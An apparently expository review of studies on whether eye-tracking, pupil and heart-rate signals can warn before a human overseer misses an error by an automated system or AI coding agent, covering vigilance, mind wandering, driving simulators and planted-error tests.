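In steady light, the pupil widens slightly when something demands attention, and its size partly reflects activity in the brain systems that control alertness. Researchers distinguish baseline pupil size, measured before an event, from the task-evoked response, the change after the event. Martin and colleagues tested whether either measure tracked the vigilance decrement in a visual task.

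In the first experiment, 28 students watched four small striped patches for 30 minutes without a break. The patches turned together, like clock hands, twice a second. Six times a minute, one patch briefly fell out of step and the student had to press the space bar. The patches were equally bright, so they did not themselves make the pupil change size.

| Measure | First ten minutes | Second ten minutes | Third ten minutes |
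|---|---|---|---|
| Targets detected (hits) | 69.2% | 62.5% | 59.6% |
| Response time for hits | 651 ms | 687 ms | 704 ms |
| Criterion (c) | 0.96 | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| Pupil response around a button press, relative to the first ten minutes | – | 2.3 percentage points smaller | 4.0 percentage points smaller |

The false-alarm rate stayed at about 1%, and d′ did not change significantly from its average of 2.9. Martin and colleagues conclude that the students became more reluctant to report a target but no worse at recognising one. With 28 people, the study could have missed a small drop in d′. Lapses would also raise the criterion, and Martin and colleagues suspect that mind wandering contributed. They did not ask the students about their thoughts because the questions would have acted as short breaks.

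The scoring may also explain some of the decline in hits. A press counted as a hit only if it came between 225 and 1,156 ms after the target, so as the students slowed down, more correct presses may have arrived too late. A deadline affected the results in an experiment by Gartenberg and colleagues. When they applied a 1.5-second deadline, a task that relied on memory seemed harder than one that did not, but without it, accuracy was the same on both tasks.

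Baseline pupil size was a poor guide to performance. When measured just before targets and presses, it did not change significantly over the half-hour. Its minute-by-minute average dropped sharply at first and then rose steadily until the end, while detection kept getting worse. In earlier studies, poor performance accompanied large baseline pupils in some cases and small ones in others. Van den Brink and colleagues found the best performance at medium pupil sizes after removing the trend over time, so an alarm might need both an upper and a lower limit.

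The task-evoked pupil response did shrink as performance declined, as it had in a 48-minute listening vigil that Beatty reported in 1982. But in Martin and colleagues' experiment, the shrinkage was statistically significant only around button presses, whether correct or mistaken, and not after missed targets.

About 1.3 seconds after a target the student failed to report, the pupil had widened by 2.7% on average, compared with at most 0.3% after an ordinary tick. The eye may therefore react to some errors that the person never reports, which could in principle justify asking for a second look. Martin and colleagues caution that late button presses, which also widen the pupil, may have produced part of the effect. The difference was also no longer significant in the last ten minutes, when a prompt would have been most useful.

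In the second experiment, 25 people watched a single patch and pressed a key whenever it flipped on its side, which happened every 4 to 12 seconds. They did this for three blocks of about 13 minutes, with a minute's rest between blocks. Responses slowed within every block. Baseline pupil size decreased during the first two blocks but not during the third, when it was largest overall even though performance was worst. Baseline pupil size was also about the same before the fastest fifth of responses as before the slowest fifth.

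Task-evoked pupil responses were largest at the start of the first block, when people performed best, but were otherwise less consistent. Over all trials, slower reactions went with slightly smaller pupil responses (a correlation of −0.16), but the average response was larger for the slowest fifth of reactions than for the fastest fifth. In the first experiment, the speed of individual reactions was not significantly related to either pupil measure. One can therefore infer very little from a single pupil response, and Martin and colleagues recommend using the measure only when it is averaged over many events.

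This is a serious obstacle for a live warning, because measuring a task-evoked response requires an event whose timing is known, and oversight work rarely includes one. If software could detect when an AI error appeared, it could report the error itself. Approval prompts are a partial exception, but an overseer who receives 20 prompts an hour would need an hour and a half to produce an average over 30 of them, and the prompts would differ in length, brightness and difficulty. Baseline pupil size can be measured all the time, but it did not follow performance.

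### Combining several eye measures

A model that combines several eye measures may succeed where each measure alone fails. Van Orden and colleagues tried this with a task that shows performance continuously. Participants had to use a trackball to keep a disc inside a ring while a simulated wind pushed it about, for 53 minutes on each of two days. The researchers calculated the frequency and duration of blinks and fixations, and average pupil size, over a one-minute window that moved forward in ten-second steps.

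Most of the 29 participants tracked well throughout. Van Orden and colleagues analysed only the nine who performed poorly at times in both sessions, because a model cannot be trained to detect poor performance on data that contain none. On average, these nine got worse for 11 minutes and then levelled off, but individuals fluctuated widely around that trend, so elapsed time would be a poor substitute for a sensor in a job like this.

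The models estimated tracking error from the eye measures. The table gives the average correlation between estimated and actual error.

| Model | Session used to build it | The person's other session |
|---|---|---|
| Regression for each person | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| General regression, adjusted for each person | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Neural network for each person | 0.85 | 0.62 |

The neural networks performed best in the session they were trained on, but most of that advantage disappeared on another day. The paper's summary also includes a correlation of 0.82, but this comes from networks trained on both sessions, so it does not test prediction. The 0.67 may also be slightly too high, because the general part of that model used data from both sessions of all nine people. A correlation of about 0.6 is still impressive for a camera, since it means the eye measures accounted for more than a third of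 the minute-by-minute variation in performance on a new day.

The networks' correlations on the other session varied greatly between people, though, from 0.32 to 0.88. Van Orden and colleagues compared each person's estimates with other people's tracking to see what correlations chance could produce, and concluded that a correlation below 0.64 might not be meaningful. More than half of the networks' cross-session correlations were below that.

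Total fixation time was the most useful measure in the general model, alone accounting for 45% of the variation. Less fixation time meant worse tracking. Van Orden and colleagues suggest that the slow, rolling eye movements of drowsy people reduced fixation time because the software did not count them as fixations. Following the disc smoothly with the eyes would also have reduced it, so the measure may work partly because of the eye movements this task produces, and it might not carry over to someone reading code.

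Van Orden and colleagues tested each model only on people whose data had gone into it. They also left out the 20 participants who mostly performed well, so it is unknown how often the models would have raised false alarms about them. A model built for one person needs recordings of that person performing badly, which are awkward to collect in a job where mistakes do harm.

### Brief lapses within a single glance

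Gartenberg and colleagues used eye movements to examine what goes wrong during each judgment. Their participants played air traffic controllers for 40 minutes. Every two seconds, two coloured letters appeared far apart on the screen for about half a second. One pair in thirty was a combination that meant an impending collision. Because people had to look at both letters to judge the pair, the researchers could divide each trial into the time taken to reach the first letter, move on to the second, and respond.

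All three stages became slower as the session went on, and people looked at both letters less often. Some misses were therefore failures of search, in which the second letter vanished before the person had looked at it. An eye tracker can establish this with reasonable confidence. People also became less willing to respond and slightly worse at telling the critical pairs from the others.

Gartenberg and colleagues explain the slowing with microlapses, interruptions in thinking that last only tens of milliseconds and become more frequent over time. In their model, one microlapse makes another more likely within the same trial, so the last stage should slow the most, and it did. But the last stage was already the longest, so it would have shown the largest increase even if every stage had slowed by the same percentage. The first two stages did not differ in how much they slowed, which gives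 the compounding idea less support. The eye tracker recorded only the delays, and a person who had stopped trying hard might produce the same ones.

Delays this short matter when an error is visible for half a second. They would rarely cause anyone to miss a vehicle that drifts for eight seconds, or a fault in code that stays on the screen all afternoon. For those jobs, the more relevant lapse is when a person's mind wanders for many seconds while their eyes keep moving over the work.

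### Detecting a wandering mind

Most gaze research on this kind of lapse concerns reading, which makes it relevant to people who review text or code. In a typical study, people read on a screen while a tracker records their eyes, and they are occasionally asked whether they were thinking about the text. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* (Mézière, Hautala and colleagues, 2025) pooled 16 such datasets and examined 11 eye measures. Only two differed reliably between attentive and inattentive reading. When their minds wandered, people skipped slightly more words and looked at each word fewer times.

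The second effect was larger, but it comes from only four datasets, whose results varied considerably. In two of them, both from a study of children, experts had identified mind wandering by inspecting eye movements, so finding that eye movements differ during mind wandering is partly circular. For blinks, the average difference was almost exactly zero across the seven datasets that Mézière and colleagues could pool, although *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* lists more frequent blinking as a sign of mind wandering.

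Of these datasets, the one from Schad and colleagues comes closest to the case of an overseer missing an error. They planted mistakes in stories and treated an overlooked mistake as the sign of mindless reading, instead of asking readers about their thoughts. Mézière and colleagues list this study among those that found no difference between mindless and attentive reading in how long readers looked at individual words.

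Machine-learning models can combine many weak signs, including how irregular a person's fixations are. Bixler and D'Mello designed models to work on readers whose data the models had not seen, and these identified mind wandering with 59% to 74% accuracy. This is better than chance but hard to use. Readers' minds wander 20% to 40% of the time, so at a rate of 30%, a device that never sounded an alarm would be right 70% of the time. Much of this evidence also comes from one group of readers, because five of the six machine-learning studies that Mézière and colleagues included used the same dataset.

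Gaze-based attention detectors are also hard to transfer to new tasks. *Combining Implicit and Explicit Feature Extraction for Eye Tracking* tested a model that classifies whether people are attending to the outside world or to their own thoughts. On tasks it had not been trained on, the model was right 62% of the time, compared with 61% for an earlier model. A builder could not safely assume that a detector developed on novels or museum texts would work for someone using a code editor.

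*Gaze-based detection of mind wandering during audio-guided panorama viewing* reports somewhat better results, with an area under the curve of at least 0.80 among 27 people. Given one focused moment and one wandering moment, the detector could tell which was which about four times in five. It used just one second of eye data at a time, including how far the two eyes turned towards each other, which can change when a person stops focusing on what is in front of them. But it learned to separate full focus from mind wandering, and much of a working day probably lies somewhere in between.

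Gaze can also provide some information about comprehension. *Webcam-based eye tracking to detect mind wandering and comprehension errors* (Hutt, Wong and colleagues, 2022) found that webcam recordings could help predict both. In *An automated behavioral measure of mind wandering*, gaze-based estimates of inattention correlated at −0.37 with how well people understood a text, compared with −0.21 for readers' own reports. The gaze estimates accounted for only about 14% of the variation in comprehension.

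### Looking at an error and understanding it

| Recording | What it shows well | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes closed for several seconds | The person cannot see the display | Whether they are asleep or resting their eyes |
| Gaze away from the screen | They are not looking at the AI system's output | Whether something else in the job required it |
| Gaze never reaches the faulty line | They did not read that line | Whether they would have recognised the fault |
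| Gaze rests on the faulty line | The line was in plain view | Whether they took it in and judged it correctly |

The last row is the hardest for a builder, because people can look at something without noticing it, and drivers have crashed with their eyes on the hazard. A ten-second look at the refund calculation in Dissanayake and colleagues' study could mean that the reviewer was working through an example, was confused by the code or was thinking about something else. Other eye measures do not easily distinguish these possibilities. Rivas-Vidal, Calvo Cordoba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 47 studies in *Combining EEG and eye-tracking for cognitive and physiological states monitoring* and found that fatigue, workload and stress produce overlapping signs in the eyes and brain. Recording both helped to separate these states, but few employers could ask a code reviewer to wear electrodes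 all day.

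## What recordings of people overseeing automated systems show

In most of the eye and heart studies described so far, people were reading, flying drones or watching for simple signals, and few had to find a fault in an automated system's work. The coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues is closer to real oversight. Participants wore an eye tracker and heart sensors while checking an AI agent's code, and the researchers knew which code was wrong.

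### Checking a coding agent's work

Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools about times when they had accepted output without checking it closely. Some had skipped the check deliberately because little was at stake. Others realised they hadn't been checking closely only when something went wrong. One said that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". The interviewees associated careless checking with many different signs, from short prompts to slouching, so the researchers decided to record several signals in the main experiment.

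In that experiment, 36 people aged 19 to 35 with at least basic knowledge of Python programming used the agent for six short tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a silent defect: it was wrong but passed the supplied checks. In the other two, the code failed the checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done.

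Smart glasses recorded gaze and pulse, a Garmin watch measured heart activity and breathing, and software logged typing, cursor movements and other actions. After each task, participants rated their confidence in the solution and how thoroughly they had checked it.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. The rate varied widely between defects. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund fault in the Billing task, but only one of 12 fixed the fault in the Conflicts task, where the code merged two classes if one began just as the other ended. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

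Participants rarely suspected that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. The logs and their messages to the agent show how far they got.

| What the participant did | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible fault, but not the one in the code | 5 |
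| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In the 14 misses in the last three rows, people were evidently thinking about what the code should do, so a warning about their attention would probably not have helped much. Poor attention could explain some of the other 29 misses, but the log would look the same if an alert person hadn't thought of the right test.

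### What the sensors recorded

Dissanayake and colleagues discarded the pulse signal from the glasses because it was so noisy. None of the watch's heart and breathing measures differed reliably between correct, silently defective and visibly failing code, or between resolved and missed defects.

The watch data did show bodily arousal declining gradually over the session, but people improved, resolving 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Practice and the feedback between rounds probably explain the improvement. Even so, an alarm triggered by falling arousal would have gone off mostly in the second half of the session, when people were resolving more defects.

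The gaze results no longer looked more promising when the researchers compared each person's gaze across two silent defects, using the sixteen participants who resolved one and missed the other.

| Gaze measure | Resolved, all participants | Missed, all participants | Difference within the 16 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixations per minute | 147 | 167 | About 7 more when they resolved the defect |
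| Saccades per minute | 169 | 197 | Not significant |
| Average saccade size | 7.1° | 8.4° | Not significant |

In the pooled data, a higher fixation rate was associated with missing the defect, but within individuals it was associated with resolving it. The most likely reason is that people who are good at finding defects tend to make fewer fixations in general, much as overseers P and Q in the earlier example differed in both their usual HRV and their error rate. An alarm based on the pooled data would respond to a rise in a person's fixation rate, when it should respond to a fall.

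Even the within-person result is uncertain. When Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for time on task, task order and repeated measurements, a higher fixation rate multiplied the odds of resolving a defect by an estimated 1.67. The plausible range, 0.87 to 3.22, includes 1, so there may be no effect.

The negative heart results may partly reflect how the researchers took and analyzed the measurements. They used a wrist sensor, which is a weak choice for someone who is typing, and averaged each signal over a whole task. The silent-defect tasks lasted nearly eight minutes on average, so a 20-second lapse would barely have changed the result. A chest strap and a finer analysis might do better. But an employer who used similar watches and averages should expect no help in telling a careful review from a careless one.

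### Time on task and pauses

Time on task and time without typing, which can be measured without a body sensor, did better. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. They went without typing for 62% of the time when they resolved a defect, compared with 43% when they missed one. Multiplying these averages suggests that people spent roughly four of the extra five minutes not typing, perhaps because they had stopped to read and think.

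Finding the defect may itself explain the extra time. Someone who finds a defect then has to fix it, often by asking the agent for a correction, waiting for the reply and running the checks again. This makes the task longer, and the waiting adds time without typing. The averages cover the whole task, including any work after the discovery. If most of the extra time came after the discovery, then missing the defect made the task shorter, and time on task gives no warning of a miss. To find out, a researcher would have to compare how long people spent on the code before anyone recognised the defect, for example until the code first passed the checks.

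The thoroughness ratings have a similar weakness. People rated their own thoroughness 4.1 out of 5 on average when they caught a silent defect and 3.5 when they missed it, and the difference also appeared within the 16 people who did both. But they gave the ratings at the end, when those who had caught a defect had good reason to feel thorough.

An alarm based on a fixed minimum review time would be crude. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on Conflicts, where almost everyone missed the defect, and 6.1 minutes on Billing, where most people caught it. An alarm for reviews shorter than seven minutes would therefore have gone off more often in the task that people did well. Comparing each review with the usual time for similar code would make more sense. If a reviewer spends two minutes on a change that normally takes eight, the software can detect this at the moment of approval, before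 the code does any harm.

People also seemed more likely to resolve a silent defect right after a visible failure. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The visible failure may have briefly made people more alert, but the second figure comes from only six participants. Overall, people caught about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already encountered a visible failure in that round.

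None of this tests for a vigilance decrement. The tasks were short, with questionnaires between them, and people improved as the session went on. Four of every six pieces of code the agent delivered were wrong, whereas errors in a real oversight post may be very rare. Dissanayake and colleagues also don't report how often people "corrected" code that was already right, so we can't separate discriminability from the response criterion. Their study is better evidence about people who stay busy but check the wrong thing, and the sensors showed no reliable sign of that.

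### Watching for what an automated car misses

Monitoring an automated car is much more like a classic vigilance task. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton ran two 40-minute experiments in a driving simulator, in which people watched for hazards the car's automation could not detect. In the first, reported in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants' detection of hazards fell steeply and their reactions slowed as the drive went on. They found the monitoring demanding and distressing.

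In the second experiment, 60 licensed drivers travelled along a foggy road. Every two or four seconds they passed a car stopped at a junction, and they had to press a button if it jutted into their lane, as about one in 19 did. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reports that accuracy dropped by 7% to 21% over the drive. Even in the first ten minutes, the success rate was at most about 88%.

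Most of that drop came between the first and second ten-minute periods. People caught fewer hazards when the cars came faster and when they couldn't predict which side of the road the next one would be on. They became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones and more reluctant to respond. Some of the reluctance may have come from the practice drive, which had twice as many dangerous cars and so led people to expect more of them. That would not explain why they became worse at telling the two kinds apart.

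Greenlee and colleagues conclude that the drivers were overloaded, but McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, emphasise that an automated car on a monotonous motorway gives the driver too little to do. The second experiment doesn't settle the disagreement, because faster events lowered detection overall, as the overload account predicts, but did not make the decline significantly steeper. The experiment did find a decline, but it included no eye or heart recordings, so it can't show whether a sensor could have picked it up.

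In *Mind the road*, Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025) adapted the task and added an eye tracker, a chest belt and brain recordings. Twenty-eight people each did two one-hour night drives, steering in one and only monitoring in the other. In the automated drive, eye closure (PERCLOS) was higher from the start and roughly doubled over the hour. Participants reported feeling sleepier after both drives, and they were about 16 ms slower on a separate reaction test than before the first drive.

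Even so, they judged almost 99% of the parked cars correctly in both drives, and their reactions to the dangerous cars did not slow significantly in either. A PERCLOS alarm would have interrupted people who were still doing the job. Scanlon and colleagues describe a similar result in *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, an earlier simulator study in which people showed bodily signs of fatigue but did not respond more slowly over time.

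The 99% accuracy figure may overstate how well people detected hazards, because only about one parked car in seven was dangerous. If the figure covers all the cars, and every mistake was a missed hazard, people could have missed almost one hazard in ten. The task was also easy, since each car stayed visible for 3.5 seconds, compared with about a third of a second in Greenlee and colleagues' second experiment. A drowsy person may still notice something that is in view for several seconds, and many of the errors that overseers look for last at least that long. The steep declines in the earlier experiments may therefore exaggerate the problem for overseers who look for such errors.

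Heart-rate variability did not change significantly during the automated drive. It rose in the manual drive, where people had more to do, from 163 ms in the first ten minutes to 193 ms in the last. Scanlon and colleagues used a measure equivalent to SDNN, calculated over one minute, and these averages are suspiciously high for seated people. Software that missed two heartbeats a minute could turn a true value of 50 ms into about 150 ms. Because errors this large are possible, the recordings are weak evidence for or against a change in heart-rate variability.

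### Looking at a hazard without responding

The Tempe operator missed the pedestrian because she was looking down, which a gaze alarm can detect. But drivers can also crash while looking at the hazard. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 106 drivers supervise highly reliable automation in three experiments on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front pulled out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it, including some who had been explicitly instructed about the system's limits and their own responsibility.

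A gaze monitor would have classed all 21 drivers as attentive. Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers must understand that they need to act, as well as look at the threat. Some of the 21 may have expected the car to brake, as it had reliably done before. The setting could have encouraged this, since people on a test track may assume that nobody would let them come to harm, and a garbage bag does not look very dangerous. Still, the result makes eyes on the road weak evidence of safety.

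Drivers also look at different things when the car drives itself. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, cite a study by Morando and colleagues in which people watched the road 76% of the time when driving manually but 64% with automation on. In their own experiment, 27 people wore eye-tracking glasses for two ten-minute simulated drives, one manual and one automated. Each drive passed ten billboards showing the logos of well-known brands. A surprise memory test followed.

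People were more likely to look at the billboards, and to recognise them afterwards, when the car was driving itself. They looked at the billboards less towards the end of the automated drive but remembered them just as well, so they were still taking in their surroundings. Jalal Eddine and colleagues suggest that automation frees some attention, which then goes to things unrelated to driving.

Some of the extra looking in this experiment went to advertisements, which makes gaze spread harder to use as a warning. Other researchers treat a wide spread of gaze in an automated car as a sign that the driver is keeping track of the situation. Software would need to record what an overseer looks at as well as how widely their gaze ranges.

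### Signals before a takeover

Some automated cars let drivers do other things until the system alerts them to take control. In *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving*, Du, Yang and Zhou (2020) recorded 102 university students in this situation. Before each of eight takeovers, the student spent about 90 seconds on an easy or a hard memory task on a tablet. Then a voice said "Takeover" four or seven seconds before the hazard.

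During the hard task, SDNN was slightly lower, and gaze was narrower and rested less on the road. Task difficulty accounted for about 1% of the relevant variation in SDNN and 16% in gaze spread. Gaze looks like a much better signal, but part of its advantage may be trivial, because the harder task probably kept people's eyes on the tablet. That would narrow their gaze whatever their mental state.

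Du and colleagues compared gaze and heart-rate variability during the takeover with the students' own ratings of how it had gone. Only gaze spread correlated significantly with the ratings, and the correlation was tiny (−0.09). They did not test whether either signal predicted how well people took over, and list this as a question for later work.

The second-by-second results also show that heart rate responds slowly. Blinking differed between the short-notice and long-notice takeovers within two seconds of the request. Differences in heart rate between light and heavy traffic took about 12 seconds to appear, by which time the car would have reached the hazard.

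Prendez (2026), in *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, tried to predict takeovers partly from the way people drove. The analysis covered 36 people who took part in a scripted video meeting while a simulated car drove itself. Near the end of the meeting, roadworks blocked the lane. Half of the drivers received an urgent warning six seconds beforehand, and the other half received a milder one 15 seconds beforehand. Prendez measured vigilance by how long they took to respond.

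The experiment had no heart sensor because its designers had not intended it as a study of vigilance. Prendez used steering and braking data instead of body sensors because cars already record them. Models that combined these data with time spent looking at the meeting, the type of warning and several questionnaire answers predicted response times with a typical error of about one second.

The steering and braking data come from the takeover itself. A driver who responds late has less room and may have to swerve, so sharp steering is probably a result of the slow response. The time drivers spent looking at the meeting is more useful because it comes from before the warning, and those who looked for longer responded more slowly.

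The way Prendez chose the predictors also tends to make the error look smaller than it would be for a new driver. Prendez started with 132 variables for 36 people and selected the predictors using everyone's data. Each model then predicted the response of a person left out of its training, but that person's data had already influenced which variables the model used.

Response time is a doubtful measure of vigilance here too, because drivers may have taken longer to respond when they had more time. They took 1.9 seconds on average to respond to the urgent warning and 4.4 seconds to the milder one, which came nine seconds earlier. Drivers who received the milder warning still had about 10.6 seconds left when they responded, compared with about 4.1 seconds for those who received the urgent one.

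### Which misses the studies captured

The studies differ in how many missed errors they contain and in how well their recordings distinguish between failures to look, failures to notice and misjudgments.

| Study or case | What people missed | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 43 silent defects | At least five people saw revealing evidence and misread it; the rest are hard to sort |
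| Greenlee and colleagues' second experiment | Dangerous cars in view for a third of a second | Could be any of the three, since nobody tracked the drivers' eyes |
| Scanlon and colleagues | A few dangerous cars | Too few to sort |
| Victor and colleagues | A car or bag in the lane | Looked at it, then failed to notice the danger or misjudged it |
| The Tempe crash | A pedestrian | Did not look in time |
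| Jalal Eddine and colleagues | No automation error to miss | None |
| Du and colleagues; Prendez | Nothing, because the system announced that it needed help | None |

The first row is hard to classify because Dissanayake and colleagues report how often people moved their eyes, but not whether they looked at the faulty line. In the 29 participant-task combinations where the participant did not go beyond the supplied or general checks, some participants may never have read that line and others may have read it twice. An eye tracker accurate enough to distinguish these cases would be more useful than one that only counts fixations, because participants who missed the line need a prompt to look at it, while those who read it need a better test.

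More direct evidence may come from George Mason University's *CXC*, a project on how perceived risk affects people's willingness to cross-check an AI system's output. It uses eye tracking to measure where participants direct their attention and pupil size to measure their mental load. The researchers planned to begin collecting data for the first main study in autumn 2026.

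## Testing whether a signal warns before an error is missed

None of the studies described so far recorded an alarm sounding before an overseer missed an AI error. To find out whether a sensor can give such a warning, a builder has to test it on people doing the job in question. The test has six steps:

1. Define what counts as a miss.
2. Obtain errors whose time and place the builder knows.
3. Fix how far ahead the alarm must come.
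4. Build a model that turns the recordings into an alarm.
5. Test the model on new people and new days.
6. Compare it with a simple rule, such as time on shift.

The alarm should stay silent during the test. If it sounded, it might prevent the miss it predicted, and a correct alarm would then look like a false one.

### Defining the miss

A sensor can look accurate because researchers tested it against something easier to predict than a missed error. Kelley, Vogl and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Monitoring Under Varied Conditions of Workload and Fatigue*, distinguish detecting a state, such as fatigue, from predicting that performance will get worse. They work for the US Army, which hopes to build helicopters that take over some tasks when a pilot's signals indicate worse flying. Their study varied fatigue and workload together, in tasks ranging from basic laboratory tests to simulated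 flight, and found pupil diameter especially sensitive to fatigue.

Pupil size is therefore a promising sign of a person's state, but it has not yet been shown to warn of errors. Kelley and colleagues also note earlier findings that pupils shrink with fatigue and widen under high workload. A tired overseer with a heavy workload might therefore have pupils of ordinary size.

In *Psychophysiological models of hypovigilance detection* (2023), Marois, Kopf and colleagues reviewed attempts to detect low vigilance from bodily signals. They screened 11,792 records and kept 21 studies, which were mostly about drivers and averaged about 20 participants each. The studies checked their sensors against very different standards, including people's ratings of their own sleepiness, slow responses in a reaction test, eyelid closure and brain recordings. Thresholds for low vigilance varied too, so the same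 person could count as vigilant in one study and not in another. Marois and colleagues judged none of the studies to be at low overall risk of bias.

Some standards also overlapped with the signal they were used to test. In a driving study by Nguyen and colleagues, brain-wave power helped to define drowsiness and was then one of the signals used to detect it. An eye tracker would have the same unfair advantage if it were tested against PERCLOS, which is a measure of eyelid closure.

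At an oversight post, missed errors can be defined using a log that shows when each error became visible, the last moment at which the overseer could have corrected it, and whether they did so in time. Errors that the overseer misjudged rather than missed should be counted separately. The builder should set these rules before looking at the recordings, because otherwise it is too easy to drift towards whichever definition makes the sensor look best.

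### Planting known errors

If a test relies on real errors, a period with an undiscovered miss would be recorded as uneventful and attentive. A builder can avoid this by planting errors, as Dissanayake and colleagues did in their coding study.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose planting errors, which they call canaries, in the everyday output of AI agents. They suggest that a missed canary could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining. The paper reports no trial of this, but airports have used the same idea for many years.

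At many airports, a system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system reveals that the threat was artificial, and the screener inspects the bag again without it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years.

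In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry real prohibited items through security, and screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners whose hit rate on projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. This is good evidence that hit rates on planted errors reflect how well people detect real ones, at least when comparing one person with another.

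Planted errors are less reliable for estimating how many real errors people miss. Screeners caught a larger share of the projected images than of the real items, perhaps because some projected images look artificial. In an earlier study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners considered about a third of the projected images unrealistic. Planted errors that don't resemble the AI system's own mistakes could make an overseer seem better at catching errors than they are. Buser and colleagues had no usable count of false alarms, so they could not calculate d′. A builder should therefore log the correct outputs that overseers flag, as well as the planted errors they catch.

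Planting errors also changes the overseer's job by making errors more common. The airport's system put a threat into 2.9% of bag images, far more than screeners would otherwise see, which should counteract the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets. Airports welcome this, but it means overseers may perform better in a test with many planted errors than in normal work. AI oversight also needs the airports' safeguard of removing the planted item straight after the response, so that a planted error the overseer approves never reaches real use.

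### Planted errors as a rival to the sensor

Planted errors measure directly what the sensor is supposed to predict, so the main argument for using a sensor as well is speed. Buser and colleagues calculated the reliability of the airport scores, meaning the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences in skill. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took about 100 projected images per screener, provided screeners missed more than a tenth of the images. Reaching 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences for the screener, took 214 on average.

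Screeners saw about 345 projected images in half a year, so seeing 100 took seven or eight weeks. A score collected over that long can identify a screener who often misses threats, but not the afternoon when a good screener stopped paying attention.

One missed planted error is quicker but weak evidence that an overseer is inattentive. Suppose an overseer is inattentive 5% of the time, and misses 80% of planted errors when inattentive and 20% when attentive. After one miss, the chance that the overseer is inattentive is only about 17%. After two misses in a row, it is about 46%, assuming the overseer's state did not change between them.

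Planted errors can also miss short lapses in attention. If the system plants one every half-hour, a ten-minute lapse has only a one-in-three chance of containing one. A sensor records continuously, which is an advantage only if its readings are accurate enough to act on.

### How far ahead the alarm must come

The builder sets the deadline for an alarm by working back from the last moment at which the overseer could still correct the error. In the hypothetical remote-vehicle post, a vehicle drifts for eight seconds. If the person monitoring it needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and act, the alarm must sound no later than three seconds into the drift. A code reviewer can correct a fault at any time before approving the change, perhaps many minutes after reading the faulty line. A heart signal calculated over several minutes might be quick enough for the reviewer, but it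 could help the vehicle monitor only if their attention had already been poor for some time.

The builder also needs to limit how long before a miss an alarm can sound and still count as a warning, since an alarm at nine in the morning doesn't warn of a miss at four in the afternoon. The choice of limit can greatly affect the measured sensitivity. Suppose an alarm sounds at random in 13 of the 96 five-minute windows of an eight-hour shift. It would sound at least once in the ten minutes before a given miss about 25% of the time, and in the hour before it more than 80% of the time. A one-hour limit would therefore make even a random alarm appear to have excellent sensitivity.

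The model should use only recordings from before the error appeared. Later recordings may reflect the person's response to it, like the steering data in Prendez's study of automated driving. In code review, the cleanest cut-off is probably when the reviewer opens the faulty file.

### Combining eye and heart signals

Building the model requires recordings from the minutes before both missed and caught errors, ideally from the same people. Using several signals makes sense because a heart sensor keeps working when the eye tracker loses the eye, and an eye tracker can show that someone whose heartbeat looks normal has stopped looking at the screen.

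*Remote Tower Air Traffic Controller Multimodal Fatigue Detection* (Pan, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of this type for controllers who watch an airport on screens instead of through a tower window. Six instructors and 30 trainees wore eye-tracking glasses and a heart sensor during two simulator sessions of about 1.6 hours, on different days. For each minute, software calculated 12 measures, including PERCLOS, gaze entropy, SDNN and RMSSD.

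After each traffic scenario, participants rated their tiredness from 1 to 7, and the study applied that rating to every minute of the scenario. Pan and colleagues counted ratings of 1 to 3 as alert and 5 to 7 as fatigued, and left out the 4s. They acknowledge that this middle state is arguably the most valuable for early intervention. The study didn't test whether the model could predict a missed error or how early it could give a warning.

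Eye and heart measures combined gave an area under the curve of 0.90, compared with 0.82 for heart measures alone and 0.68 for eye measures alone, where 0.5 is chance. These figures come from tests on people whose other data had been used to train the model.

The low figure for the eye measures is puzzling. Pan and colleagues checked the ratings against PERCLOS and found a correlation of 0.94. But PERCLOS was also one of the eight eye measures in the model. If it followed the ratings that closely, the eye measures should have separated fatigued from alert minutes almost perfectly.

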